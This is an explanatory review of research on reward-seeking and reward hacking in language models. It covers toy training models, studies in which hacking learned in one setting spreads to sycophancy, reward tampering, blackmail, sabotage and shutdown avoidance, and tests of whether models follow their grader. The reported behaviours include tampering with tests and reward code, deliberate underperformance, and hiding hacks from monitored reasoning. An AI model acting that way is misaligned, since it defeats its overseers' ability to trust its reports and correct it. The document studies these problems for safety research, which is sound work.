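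*Physics of RL* identifies two ways that training on even a single task can favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking can start with a large skill advantage while local skill improves slowly, or it can start with no advantage but be so learnable that it comes to exceed local skill. The second way requires high learnability when reward-seeking is rare. In the example, only one attempt in a hundred trains reward-seeking skill, and its learnability would have to be about 155 for its latent to grow as fast as the local skill's.

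### Critical diversity

The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking prevails over task-specific skill after training. It finds a scaling law in which critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relation is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

We can see why from the case in which only the habit transfers. While p is small, the first equation implies that 1/p falls steadily:

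1/p (when local skill catches up) ≈ 1/p (at the start) − N·S

Here N is the number of tasks and S is the skill gap added up over the time that local skill needs to catch up, which is about 0.83 in the example. With one task, 1/p falls from 100 to 99.2. With 100 tasks, it falls to about 17, which corresponds to the 6% peak in the table. With roughly 120 tasks, 1/p would fall to almost nothing before local skill caught up, so the habit would take over. A habit that started ten times rarer, at 0.1%, would need ten times as many tasks to take over, roughly 1,200, because 1/p would start at 1,000.

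*Physics of RL* also simulates less uniform training, with up to 10,000 tasks that differ in difficulty and in how fast each skill improves. Each task is a point in an abstract space, and transfer is weaker between points that are farther apart. Reward-seeking again increased with the number of tasks, and the scaling looked similar for three different arrangements of the points. The numbers of tasks themselves mean little, because the simulation rescaled each arrangement to give a convenient critical diversity. The simulations also assumed that reward-seeking improves the score on average and that it transfers at least as well as direct skills, and the table shows that the results depend mostly on those assumptions.

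### What the equations leave out

The scaling law follows from the model's equations, so whether it describes a real network depends on how well those equations fit the network. The post lists several assumptions that it describes as unrealistic, namely that every attempt either is or is not reward-seeking, that a single number describes the habit on each task, that transfers from different tasks simply add up, and that both routes can eventually reach a perfect score. The model also assumes that the network is capable enough to infer what the grader rewards, and that training does not penalise long reasoning, since such a penalty would discourage thinking about the grader.

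Another assumption is that improving local skill does not improve reward-seeking skill. This is implausible, because a network that has worked out what a grader rewards still needs the skill to write the code. The post suggests a version in which local skill improves reward-seeking skill but not the reverse. Training would favour reward-seeking more easily in that version, so the original assumption makes the model's conclusion more conservative.

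One commenter wanted the model to include how much training and computation each skill requires. If reward-seeking works across all tasks and local skill has to be learned afresh for each, reward-seeking reaches the same score with much less of both, and training should favour it however rare it was at first. But if reasoning about the grader only helps a network that has already mastered the task, it requires extra training and computation for little gain, and the network would do better to improve its local skill further. Coding tasks are closer to the first case when their tests are faulty than when their tests are sound.

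The same commenter considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalises across environments, but rejected this because arithmetic also generalises across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. The objection also applies to the model, which assumes one general habit and many narrow skills, so that every added task favours the general habit. A real network can also learn general ways of doing tasks honestly, such as arithmetic, careful reading and checking its work. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved a model's performance in other subjects. If skills like these transfer as well as reward-seeking does, the last row of the table applies, and more tasks give reward-seeking no advantage.

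Another commenter praised the post for making the selection argument precise but noted that it holds only if updates to reward-seeking transfer. Thinking about reward might help a network discover good strategies and reuse them elsewhere. But the commenter wrote that it is also quite possible that motives specific to a context would make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn.

A network may also learn to reason about the grader only on tasks where doing so raises its reward. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained small models that could reason in two styles. The training problems were a mixture of two kinds, each suited to one style. In mixtures of 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10, the models' accuracy became nearly perfect, and the share of attempts in one style closely matched the share of problems that it suited. The models had learned to choose a style for each problem, although the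 90–10 results alone could suggest that training had strengthened one style in general. A network that did this with reward-seeking would reason about graders only on tasks with faulty tests.

How far a network tailors its policy to each task may depend on how much it trains. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that when an agent can easily recognise its environment, the best policy is tailored to each environment. But training may settle on a simpler, lower-scoring policy while there is too little data to justify the more complex one. "Do what the grader rewards" could be such a policy if it is simpler than a separate rule for each task, but so could a general habit of following instructions.

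A third commenter argued that the post's idea of reward-seeking blurs together planning ahead and treating the grader as part of the environment. For example, a health app might train a powerful agent with a score based on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might take over the computer that stores the score, or it might force the user to exercise. Both plans could require a lot of foresight, but only the first treats the grading process as something to be changed. In the post's terms, a network is a reward-seeker if it thinks about how it will be graded and optimises for that, whatever it takes the grader to be. Such a network might behave very well if it asks what a good grader would reward in a new situation.

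### When two motives earn the same reward

In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking spreads because it earns more. But many tasks have sound graders, and a network that wants to help the user and one that wants a high score would then earn the same. Edward Young of Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, published a toy model of this case in 2026. It describes a network as a mixture of motives, where motive i governs a share πᵢ of its attempts and earns an average reward rᵢ. The shares are a softmax of latents θᵢ, and training changes the latents according to

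dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ · (rᵢ − J)

where J is the average reward over all attempts. A motive gains if it does better than average, and it gains faster the more often the network already acts on it. For two motives that always earn a reward of 1, it follows that

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J)

which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also derives, for two equally rewarded answers to a prompt. The right-hand side is positive whenever the first motive is more common, so the more common motive pulls further ahead although both earn the same. Young calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

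Suppose that a network acts to help the user in 6% of its attempts and to please the grader in 4%. Both kinds of attempt always succeed, and the other 90% fail. At first, 60% of the successful attempts are motivated by helping the user. That share rises to about 82% when training has raised the success rate to 90%, and to about 92% when the success rate is 99%. If the starting percentages had been swapped, the network would have ended up mostly trying to please the grader, and its scores throughout training would have been identical.

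The two motives would lead to different behaviour only outside training, for example when a client asks for a contract that nobody will check. Young's simulations include such a pair of motives, and there too it was impossible to tell from the training scores which one training had favoured.

The effect is weaker when the network starts out competent, because 1 − J is then small. If the network started with the same 60–40 split but already succeeded in 90% of its attempts, the split would be only about 70–30 by the time it succeeded in 99%. Motives present while a network is learning something hard should therefore gain more than those present while it is refining a skill it already has.

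These equations treat training as a smooth process, in which two motives that start out equally common would stay that way. Real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. In Young's simulations with sampled attempts, a motive that happened to turn up more often in the first few updates became more likely to turn up again, and runs with the same starting point ended with different motives. The results varied more when updates were larger and used fewer attempts.

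### Honest work against hacking

Young also considers what happens when hacking earns more reward than honest work. Suppose a network can complete only 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack satisfies the grader every time. Honest attempts then earn an average reward of 0.8, and hacks earn 1.

If honest work and hacking start out equally common, the network learns to hack. If hacking starts out rare enough, the network learns honest work first. Suppose honest work gets a reward of 0.8, a hack gets 1 and a failure gets 0. If 30% of attempts are honest, 1% are hacks and the rest fail, the average reward is 0.25. The latent for honest work then grows at 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.25) = 0.165, which is 22 times as fast as the latent for hacking, at 0.01 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0075. Soon almost all attempts are honest. But once 99% are honest and 1% are hacks, the average reward is 0.802, slightly more than honest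 work gets. The latent for honest work then falls at about 0.002 while the latent for hacking rises at the same rate, so the network learns to hack, slowly at first.

Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) proved that, with smooth updates, the motive that earns the most reward always wins eventually. A good starting point can therefore only delay hacking in this model, though the delay might outlast a real training run. A good starting point offers less protection when updates depend on small samples. Some of Young's simulated runs found the hack early by chance and learned it, even from starting points that had stayed safe under smooth updates for the same length of training. A developer could remove the pressure towards hacking by fixing the grader so that the hack earns no more than honest work, but the network could still end up with either motive if both earn the same reward.

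The two toy models make different predictions about a rare habit of reasoning about graders. If the habit earns no more reward than the alternatives, Young's model predicts that they will crowd it out. If it earns more and the advantage transfers, *Physics of RL* predicts that enough tasks will make it dominant. Flawed graders should therefore matter more than the number of tasks alone, because they are what makes reasoning about the grader earn more reward.

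### Do language models follow these equations?

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards on language models. They trained models on mixed sets of transcripts, so each model began reinforcement learning as a mixture of policies, as in Young's model. Reinforcement learning then had much the same effect as in the simulations, and pressure applied in the training setting could fail to carry over to a different one. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning tended to amplify whichever of two equally rewarded motives was dominant at the start. That result carried over to similar environments but not to an outside benchmark. In both studies the researchers deliberately gave the models their starting motives, so the results show that the effect can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

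*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gave copies of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, different starting motivations by training them on different documents. After supervised training on ambiguous examples, the copies behaved very differently. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they all behaved roughly the same, with a small majority of choices favouring profit. One copy was trained on a charter that favoured other choices. The charter changed its choices by 34% with supervised training but only 8% with reinforcement learning. When this copy could reason in writing, it often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then made the profitable choice anyway.

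The training algorithm may also matter. The rich-get-richer equation assumes that each weight moves in direct proportion to its effect on reward, but developers often use Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. *Wrong the Same Way* notes that under Adam, a shortcut that starts out less common than the correct answer can overtake it. The equation rules this out when both earn the same reward.

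Some evidence comes from a full-scale training run, in which the AI company Reflection trained its open model Beam on more than 100 million attempts at tasks. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company wanted the model to admit when it did not know an answer, but at the start the model did this too rarely. Because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs, Reflection first taught the model to do this from examples.

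Some of Beam's tasks in the same run required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on these, the model began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection reduced the problem by adding two graders to its training on ordinary conversations, one that penalised needless questions and another that penalised needless requests for clarification. A habit can therefore spread to tasks where it does not help, as the toy model of reward-seeking requires, and training on those tasks can reverse the spread. But needless questions appear in the answer, where a grader can penalise them, while a network may reason about its grader without leaving any sign of it there.

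*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would choose tasks on which a language model scores better when it reasons about the grader, then train the model on examples of such reasoning until it occurs often enough to study. They would first use reinforcement learning on one task at a time to check whether the habit spreads along the predicted curve, and whether it spreads faster when the skill gap is larger. They would also measure how far the habit and each skill transfer to tasks left out of training. Finally, they would train on larger and larger sets of tasks to see whether the habit can start out rarer and still take over.

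Such an experiment could show the predicted scaling, or it could show that honest skills transfer just as well and the number of tasks matters little. Developers' own training runs are harder to interpret because tasks, graders and starting habits all change at once.

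## Does reward hacking learned in one setting appear in others?

A model may reason about a grader without leaving any visible sign, so most researchers have measured reward hacking instead. They train a model to cheat in one setting, then count how often it cheats or causes harm in settings where it wasn't trained to do either.

If a model that learns to cheat in one setting also cheats in others, it may have acquired a general motive to seek reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They think training on shortcuts that look harmless can teach a model to represent its evaluator as separate from the task, a strategy it can use anywhere.

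Another possibility is that training has changed the model's persona, meaning the kind of character whose words and actions it produces. Text on the internet portrays many characters, and those who cheat often lie and hurt people too. Rewarding a model for cheating may make it more like such a character in every respect. Or the model may simply reuse a trick that worked before, wherever the surroundings look similar. These explanations make different predictions:

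| Explanation | If a new setting needs a different trick | If harm would earn no reward | If the training prompt permits hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General motive | Hacking spreads | Harm does not spread | Hacking may spread less, because obedience also explains it |
| Changed persona | Hacking spreads | Harm spreads | Neither spreads much |
| Reused trick | Hacking does not spread | Harm does not spread | Little changes |

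### From an arithmetic game to programming exercises

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests its answer. Its training reward, R_proxy, depends on whether the test passes. A hidden score, R_true, depends on whether the answer solves the original problem, so an attempt is a hack if R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0.

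When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models on this game by reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then repeated the training, but first had the models imitate about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these answers, about 1.2%, were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the problems. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and trained it again, its hacking rate stayed near zero. Some models were less affected, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked even after imitating the same examples.

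They then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, to see whether the hacking spread. The models could see up to three test cases for each problem, and the rest were hidden. GPT-5-nano judged which of the solutions that passed the visible cases were hacks, and it agreed moderately to substantially with human judges. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. For a coding version of the model, it rose from 4% to 41%. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after imitation and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning.

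This measure is the share of hacks among all solutions that pass the visible tests, so it would also rise if the training had damaged the models' ability to program. But if the number of hacks stayed the same, Qwen2.5-7B would have to lose about 95% of its honest solutions for the share to rise from 3% to 38%.

The form of the hacks also changed. In the arithmetic game, Qwen2.5-7B almost always tampered with the test, while on HumanEval the models wrote code that fitted only the visible cases. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique. The change in form counts against the simplest version of the explanation that the models reused a trick. However, both settings involve short programs and visible tests, so a fairly narrow rule such as "get the visible test to pass by any means" would explain the results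 without any representation of a grader.

Penalizing hacks in the game also reduced them elsewhere. As Khalifa and colleagues increased the penalty during training, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of harder problems.

### From code to prose and flattery

If hacking in code and hacking in prose depend on the same internal activity, an intervention that suppresses one should suppress the other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, which hacks some programming tasks without special training. The paper used tasks with deliberately wrong tests, so only a hack could pass.

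Another model labelled the sentences in Qwen's reasoning that were about hacking and those that declined to hack. Meek and colleagues averaged the activity for each kind of sentence and subtracted the average for the rest of the same transcript. This gave two vectors, v_hack and v_decline. After scaling both to length 1, they took the direction between them:

u = (v_hack − v_decline) / ‖v_hack − v_decline‖

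Subtracting a multiple of u from the model's activity while it reasoned reduced hacking from 27% to zero at one setting. The model still solved 77% of the same problems with correct tests, compared with 75% before.

Meek and colleagues then used the same direction on 309 ordinary writing requests, where the model could satisfy a scoring rule without doing the task well, and hacking fell from 42% to 28%. A second direction, found by optimisation on the programming tasks, reduced it to 23%. Hacking fell to 6% only after they fitted a new direction with target sentences suited to the writing tasks, and the share of garbled or otherwise useless answers then rose from 4% to 11%. They also had to choose new strengths for the interventions using 91 other writing requests. Hacking in the two domains seems to share some internal activity, but much of it is specific to each.

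The direction u also affected the model's fiction. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which the main character is asked a question and an honest answer would harm them. Adding u made the characters lie more often, and subtracting it made them lie somewhat less. The words most closely associated with u, which the researchers found by a separate method, included "trick" and "disguised". No grader rewards a character for lying, so u seems to represent trickery in general more than the pursuit of reward. This fits the persona explanation best, although a model can write dishonest characters without becoming dishonest itself.

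Training has produced a similar spread from code to flattery. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model called the Hacker to find weaknesses in a reward model, which is a network that imitates people's ratings. A second network, the Auditor, tried to recognise the exploits. For a response y to a prompt x, the Hacker's reward was

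R(x, y) + λ · log A(x, y)

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. A further penalty kept the Hacker's writing close to that of the original model.

Training the Hacker only on programming tasks that it could game made it more sycophantic. When the user disagreed with a correct answer, it gave up that answer 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming programming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

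Learning either code gaming or sycophancy made the Hacker do more of the other. A reused trick is unlikely to explain this, since giving in to a user looks nothing like gaming a test. The Auditor's results support this. Beigi and colleagues measured how well an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit could recognise another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and padding answers, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, but scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two kinds was code gaming. Code gaming and sycophancy therefore produce quite different activity inside the reward model, which is what the Auditor reads.

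A general motive and a changed persona both fit this result. A model that seeks high scores might agree with users because raters like agreement, and a character who fakes test results might also be a flatterer. But training could also have damaged the model in a way unrelated to hacking, by making it less sure of its facts and so more likely to give them up. Comparing it with a model trained for equally long on programming tasks that it could not game would help rule this out. The Hacker also had an unusual incentive to avoid detection, so hacking learned in ordinary training might spread less to other settings.

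### From flattery to rewriting the reward

In an earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small-scale gaming could lead a language model to tamper with its own reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to abuse. In the early tasks, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics or overpraising a poem. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final task, which they never trained it on, gave it access to the code that calculated its reward.

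The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed what it had done. A comparison model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The comparison shows that the earlier training had some effect, because a rate of 0.14% would have produced about 140 cases in 100,000 attempts. But it is weak evidence that the model's dominant motive was to seek reward, since a model with that motive that understood the code in front of it should have tampered far more often. The result may have little bearing on current models, which are much more capable and train on many more tasks of this kind.

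### From cheating to harm that earns nothing

The spread is widest in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of code with security holes, which the accompanying text did not mention. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

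These models learned by imitating examples, without a grader, so reward-seeking cannot explain what happened. A reused coding trick cannot explain it either, because the bad answers contained no code. The persona explanation accounts for both the main result and the exception, because someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is probably not. In support of this explanation, a team at OpenAI found features inside a model that correspond to misaligned personas and control emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reviews this work and notes that emergent misalignment has since appeared in many model families, and even after training on unusual aesthetic preferences.

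Later in 2025, Taylor and colleagues tested whether harmless cheating would do the same. Their dataset, *School of Reward Hacks*, contains more than a thousand examples of a model gaming the scoring method on small tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. Models trained to imitate these examples also hacked in new settings. GPT-4.1 also gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

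In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in programming environments that the company used to train its real models. They first made sure the model knew about possible hacks. After it learned to use them, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about harmful goals of its own.

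Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models consistently learned to hack, but misalignment appeared only on some tests and in some runs. As its title indicates, that post also reports a case in which reinforcement learning alone produced hacking without severe misalignment.

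Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect more clearly in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about possible hacks. They averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. In the ninth, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the tenth, the model was a trading assistant that could frame a colleague so that the firm would expand its use of AI trading.

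During training, misalignment rose when the models began to hack. It did not rise in runs where the models never learned to hack, including those where the researchers had closed the loopholes. This separates the effect of hacking from the effects of reinforcement learning in general.

The blackmail and framing tests are not ideal for telling a persona from a self-interested motive, because a model that wanted influence could also try to avoid detection and expand AI trading. The auditor's conversations are more informative because they include chances to deceive users or help with their harmful requests for no obvious gain. The reward-hacking models scored worse on most of the ten measures, which we would not expect from reward-seeking alone.

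### What happens when the prompt permits hacking?

When MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. This technique, called inoculation prompting, follows the same logic as Betley and colleagues' security-class experiment.

Jose and Stastny got the same result. By the end of training, their inoculated models hacked as much as the uninoculated ones, but behaved about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. The inoculated and uninoculated models had the same opportunities to hack and the same reward, so neither practice at hacking nor success at it can be enough to cause the broader misalignment. What the hacking implied about the model seems to matter too, as the persona explanation predicts.

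The result does not show whether inoculation prevents a general motive to seek reward. If the prompt gives passing the tests as the only goal, a model that follows instructions and a model that seeks reward will behave identically and earn the same reward. The misalignment tests might not reveal the difference, because a reward-seeker has no reason to do harm that earns no reward.

Inoculation may also work by tying the bad behaviour to the prompt. When Khalifa and colleagues told their model to exploit the loophole during training and removed the instruction for testing, hacking almost disappeared. The model may have learned to hack when told to, without its other tendencies changing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it, so a model could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in a setting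 that resembles its training.

Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable improvement from inoculation, and average misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked the model to hack. They agreed with a commenter that the low rates and wide margins of error made this hard to interpret. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation also made their model worse at solving the arithmetic problems honestly, and this ability only partly recovered. Penalising hacks, or removing them from the examples before reinforcement learning began, preserved more of it.

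Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model a lasting belief that hacking was acceptable, so that it would not need a special prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model adopted this view, defended it in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably.

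Yet reinforcement learning made this model more misaligned. The four runs that learned to hack scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, whereas the five runs with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had already made the model more willing to use blackmail. But the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left out the blackmail test. They suggest that the documents, although they portrayed hacking as good, strengthened an association between hacking and misalignment that the model had learned in pretraining.

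A further experiment used about 19,000 documents to teach a model a new association, that reward hackers are people who judge actions by their consequences. The documents had little effect on the model's own ethical reasoning until it learned to hack. It then appealed to consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model not trained on the documents.

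This is the clearest evidence for the persona explanation. The programming grader did not reward any ethical theory, and the tricks for passing tests don't resemble one. The model took on the trait because it had read in training that reward hackers have it. The same experiments show that this process doesn't depend on what a model says it believes. The model that had read 56,000 documents in favour of hacking spoke well of it and still became more misaligned after learning to hack.

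### Does a model that cheats in one place cheat in others?

A different test is to compare finished models. If hacking came mainly from one general motive that varied in strength between models, the models that hacked most in one way should tend to hack most in other ways too.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), 12 models played text games with access to a set of files. The researchers had planted opportunities to cheat, so a program could detect each hack without interpreting the model's intentions. In some games, the model could find the answer in a hidden file or exploit a bug in the rules. In two-player games, it could read or edit its opponent's instructions. For five of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which each one cheated.

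| Model | Read the hidden answer | Exploited a bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Edited the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. Across all 12 models, the correlation between reading the hidden answer and exploiting a bug is 0.01, where 1 would mean the two rates rose together perfectly. The correlation between exploiting a bug and reading the opponent's instructions is −0.29, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 12 models.

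These results count against a single strong motive, but they don't contradict the training experiments. Khalifa et al. and Beigi et al. each changed one model through training and found that its other behaviour changed too. Roth et al. compared models that developers had trained differently, perhaps including training against particular hacks. Models also differ in which opportunities they notice, and each rate comes from only a few dozen runs. A weak general motive could be present in all of these models but hard to detect given these differences and the small number of runs.

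Three of the models also played a series of word games with memory of the earlier games. Once a model had read the hidden answer, it almost always reused that trick in later games. Roth and colleagues also told some models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing. This made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less when the prompt raised the stakes. The models may not have believed the prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about whether they seek reward.

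A model that has misunderstood its task can also appear to have a motive. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models in small grid worlds without explaining the goal. In one, the agent earned points for crossing arrow tiles, which the designers had placed to encourage it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow, a classic reward hack. But when the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score for the intended task rose from −9 to 22, out of about 45. Much of its earlier failure had come from not knowing the task.

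A misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. In another grid world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on a test of whether it would interfere with its own shutdown. Its reasoning showed that it had walked into the shutdown tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

The most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers more models. The security company Gray Swan launched it in December 2026 to report how often agents based on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

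Cheating rates vary widely among highly capable models whose developers use reinforcement learning, so such training does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%.

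These averages do not show how widely each model cheats across scenarios. A model that cheats in half of its runs might cheat about half the time in every scenario, which would suggest a general tendency, or it might cheat every time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, which would suggest separate habits. Rates for each scenario would help distinguish these patterns, especially if researchers could compare the rates before and after training a model against cheating in just one scenario.

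## Do models act on what they believe the grader wants?

Cheating rates don't show whether a model is acting from habit or seeking reward, because either can lead to the same hack. A more direct test changes only what the model believes about its grader. In the February example, a model that adds special cases out of habit should keep adding them after the change, while a reward-seeker should write whatever it now believes the grader will score highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on several models, including unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

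Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly, to include a monitor that watches a model in use as well as the program that scores it in training. They also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a schemer that pleases graders to gain power later would score highly on their test.

### Why not read the model's reasoning?

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes gives clues to why they answer as they do. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

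A model can act on a belief without writing it down. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions must have come without written reasoning about the grader. A model may also reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader wants.

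Written reasoning becomes less informative when training penalises what it contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

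A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Reading the reasoning is still useful if nobody has trained against it, since the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks at the start. But a model that mentions a hack may not explain its motive. Some models are also good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model, and that the benchmark did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

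### How to change a belief without mentioning it

One way to test this is to describe the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number and attached a note about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the request and tried to satisfy the grader. Other transcripts show why such tests can mislead. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer looked loyal although its reasoning was about reward. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues hand-picked these transcripts, so they don't show how common such reasoning is.

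They used synthetic document finetuning for their main experiments. A language model writes thousands of documents set in a world where some claim is true, such as "the grader prefers double quotes". The researchers then train the model they are testing to predict the text of these documents, much as it learned from ordinary text in pretraining. If this works, the model comes to believe the claim without being told it in the prompt.

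Each claim had about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, totalling roughly 10 million tokens. They described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI model responding to it. If they had, the tested model could have copied the behaviour from the documents without seeking reward.

Most of the claims were about Python programming style. A programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension, and can put text in single or double quotes. A program can also catch errors and continue, or stop at the first error. Højmark and colleagues chose these features because neither option is more correct than the other, so a model has little reason to switch except to satisfy someone's preference.

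### Why the grader and the user have to disagree

Early experiments failed because they planted only one preference at a time, which a model could follow for reasons other than the one being tested. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that OpenAI's leaders would want it to obey the law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users could change its style to match a grader's preference without seeking reward, by assuming that the grader rewards what users like.

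Højmark and colleagues solved this by planting two opposing preferences together. In one version of the documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in the other these preferences are swapped. A model that follows the grader should switch from comprehensions to loops between the first version and the second, while a model that follows users should switch the other way. They tested every pair among four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They included the law as a comparison because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

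Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of runs in which the model uses feature f when the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers the alternative, ¬f. The result is a difference in log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit(R) = ln(R/(1 − R))

A positive value means that the model sided with the grader. Log-odds let us compare features that a model uses at very different rates. A model that already writes comprehensions 98% of the time can barely increase that rate, but going from 98% to 99% doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%. Højmark and colleagues add one imaginary run with the feature and one without it to avoid infinite values when a feature appears in all runs or none.

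### Does the method find a motive that is known to be there?

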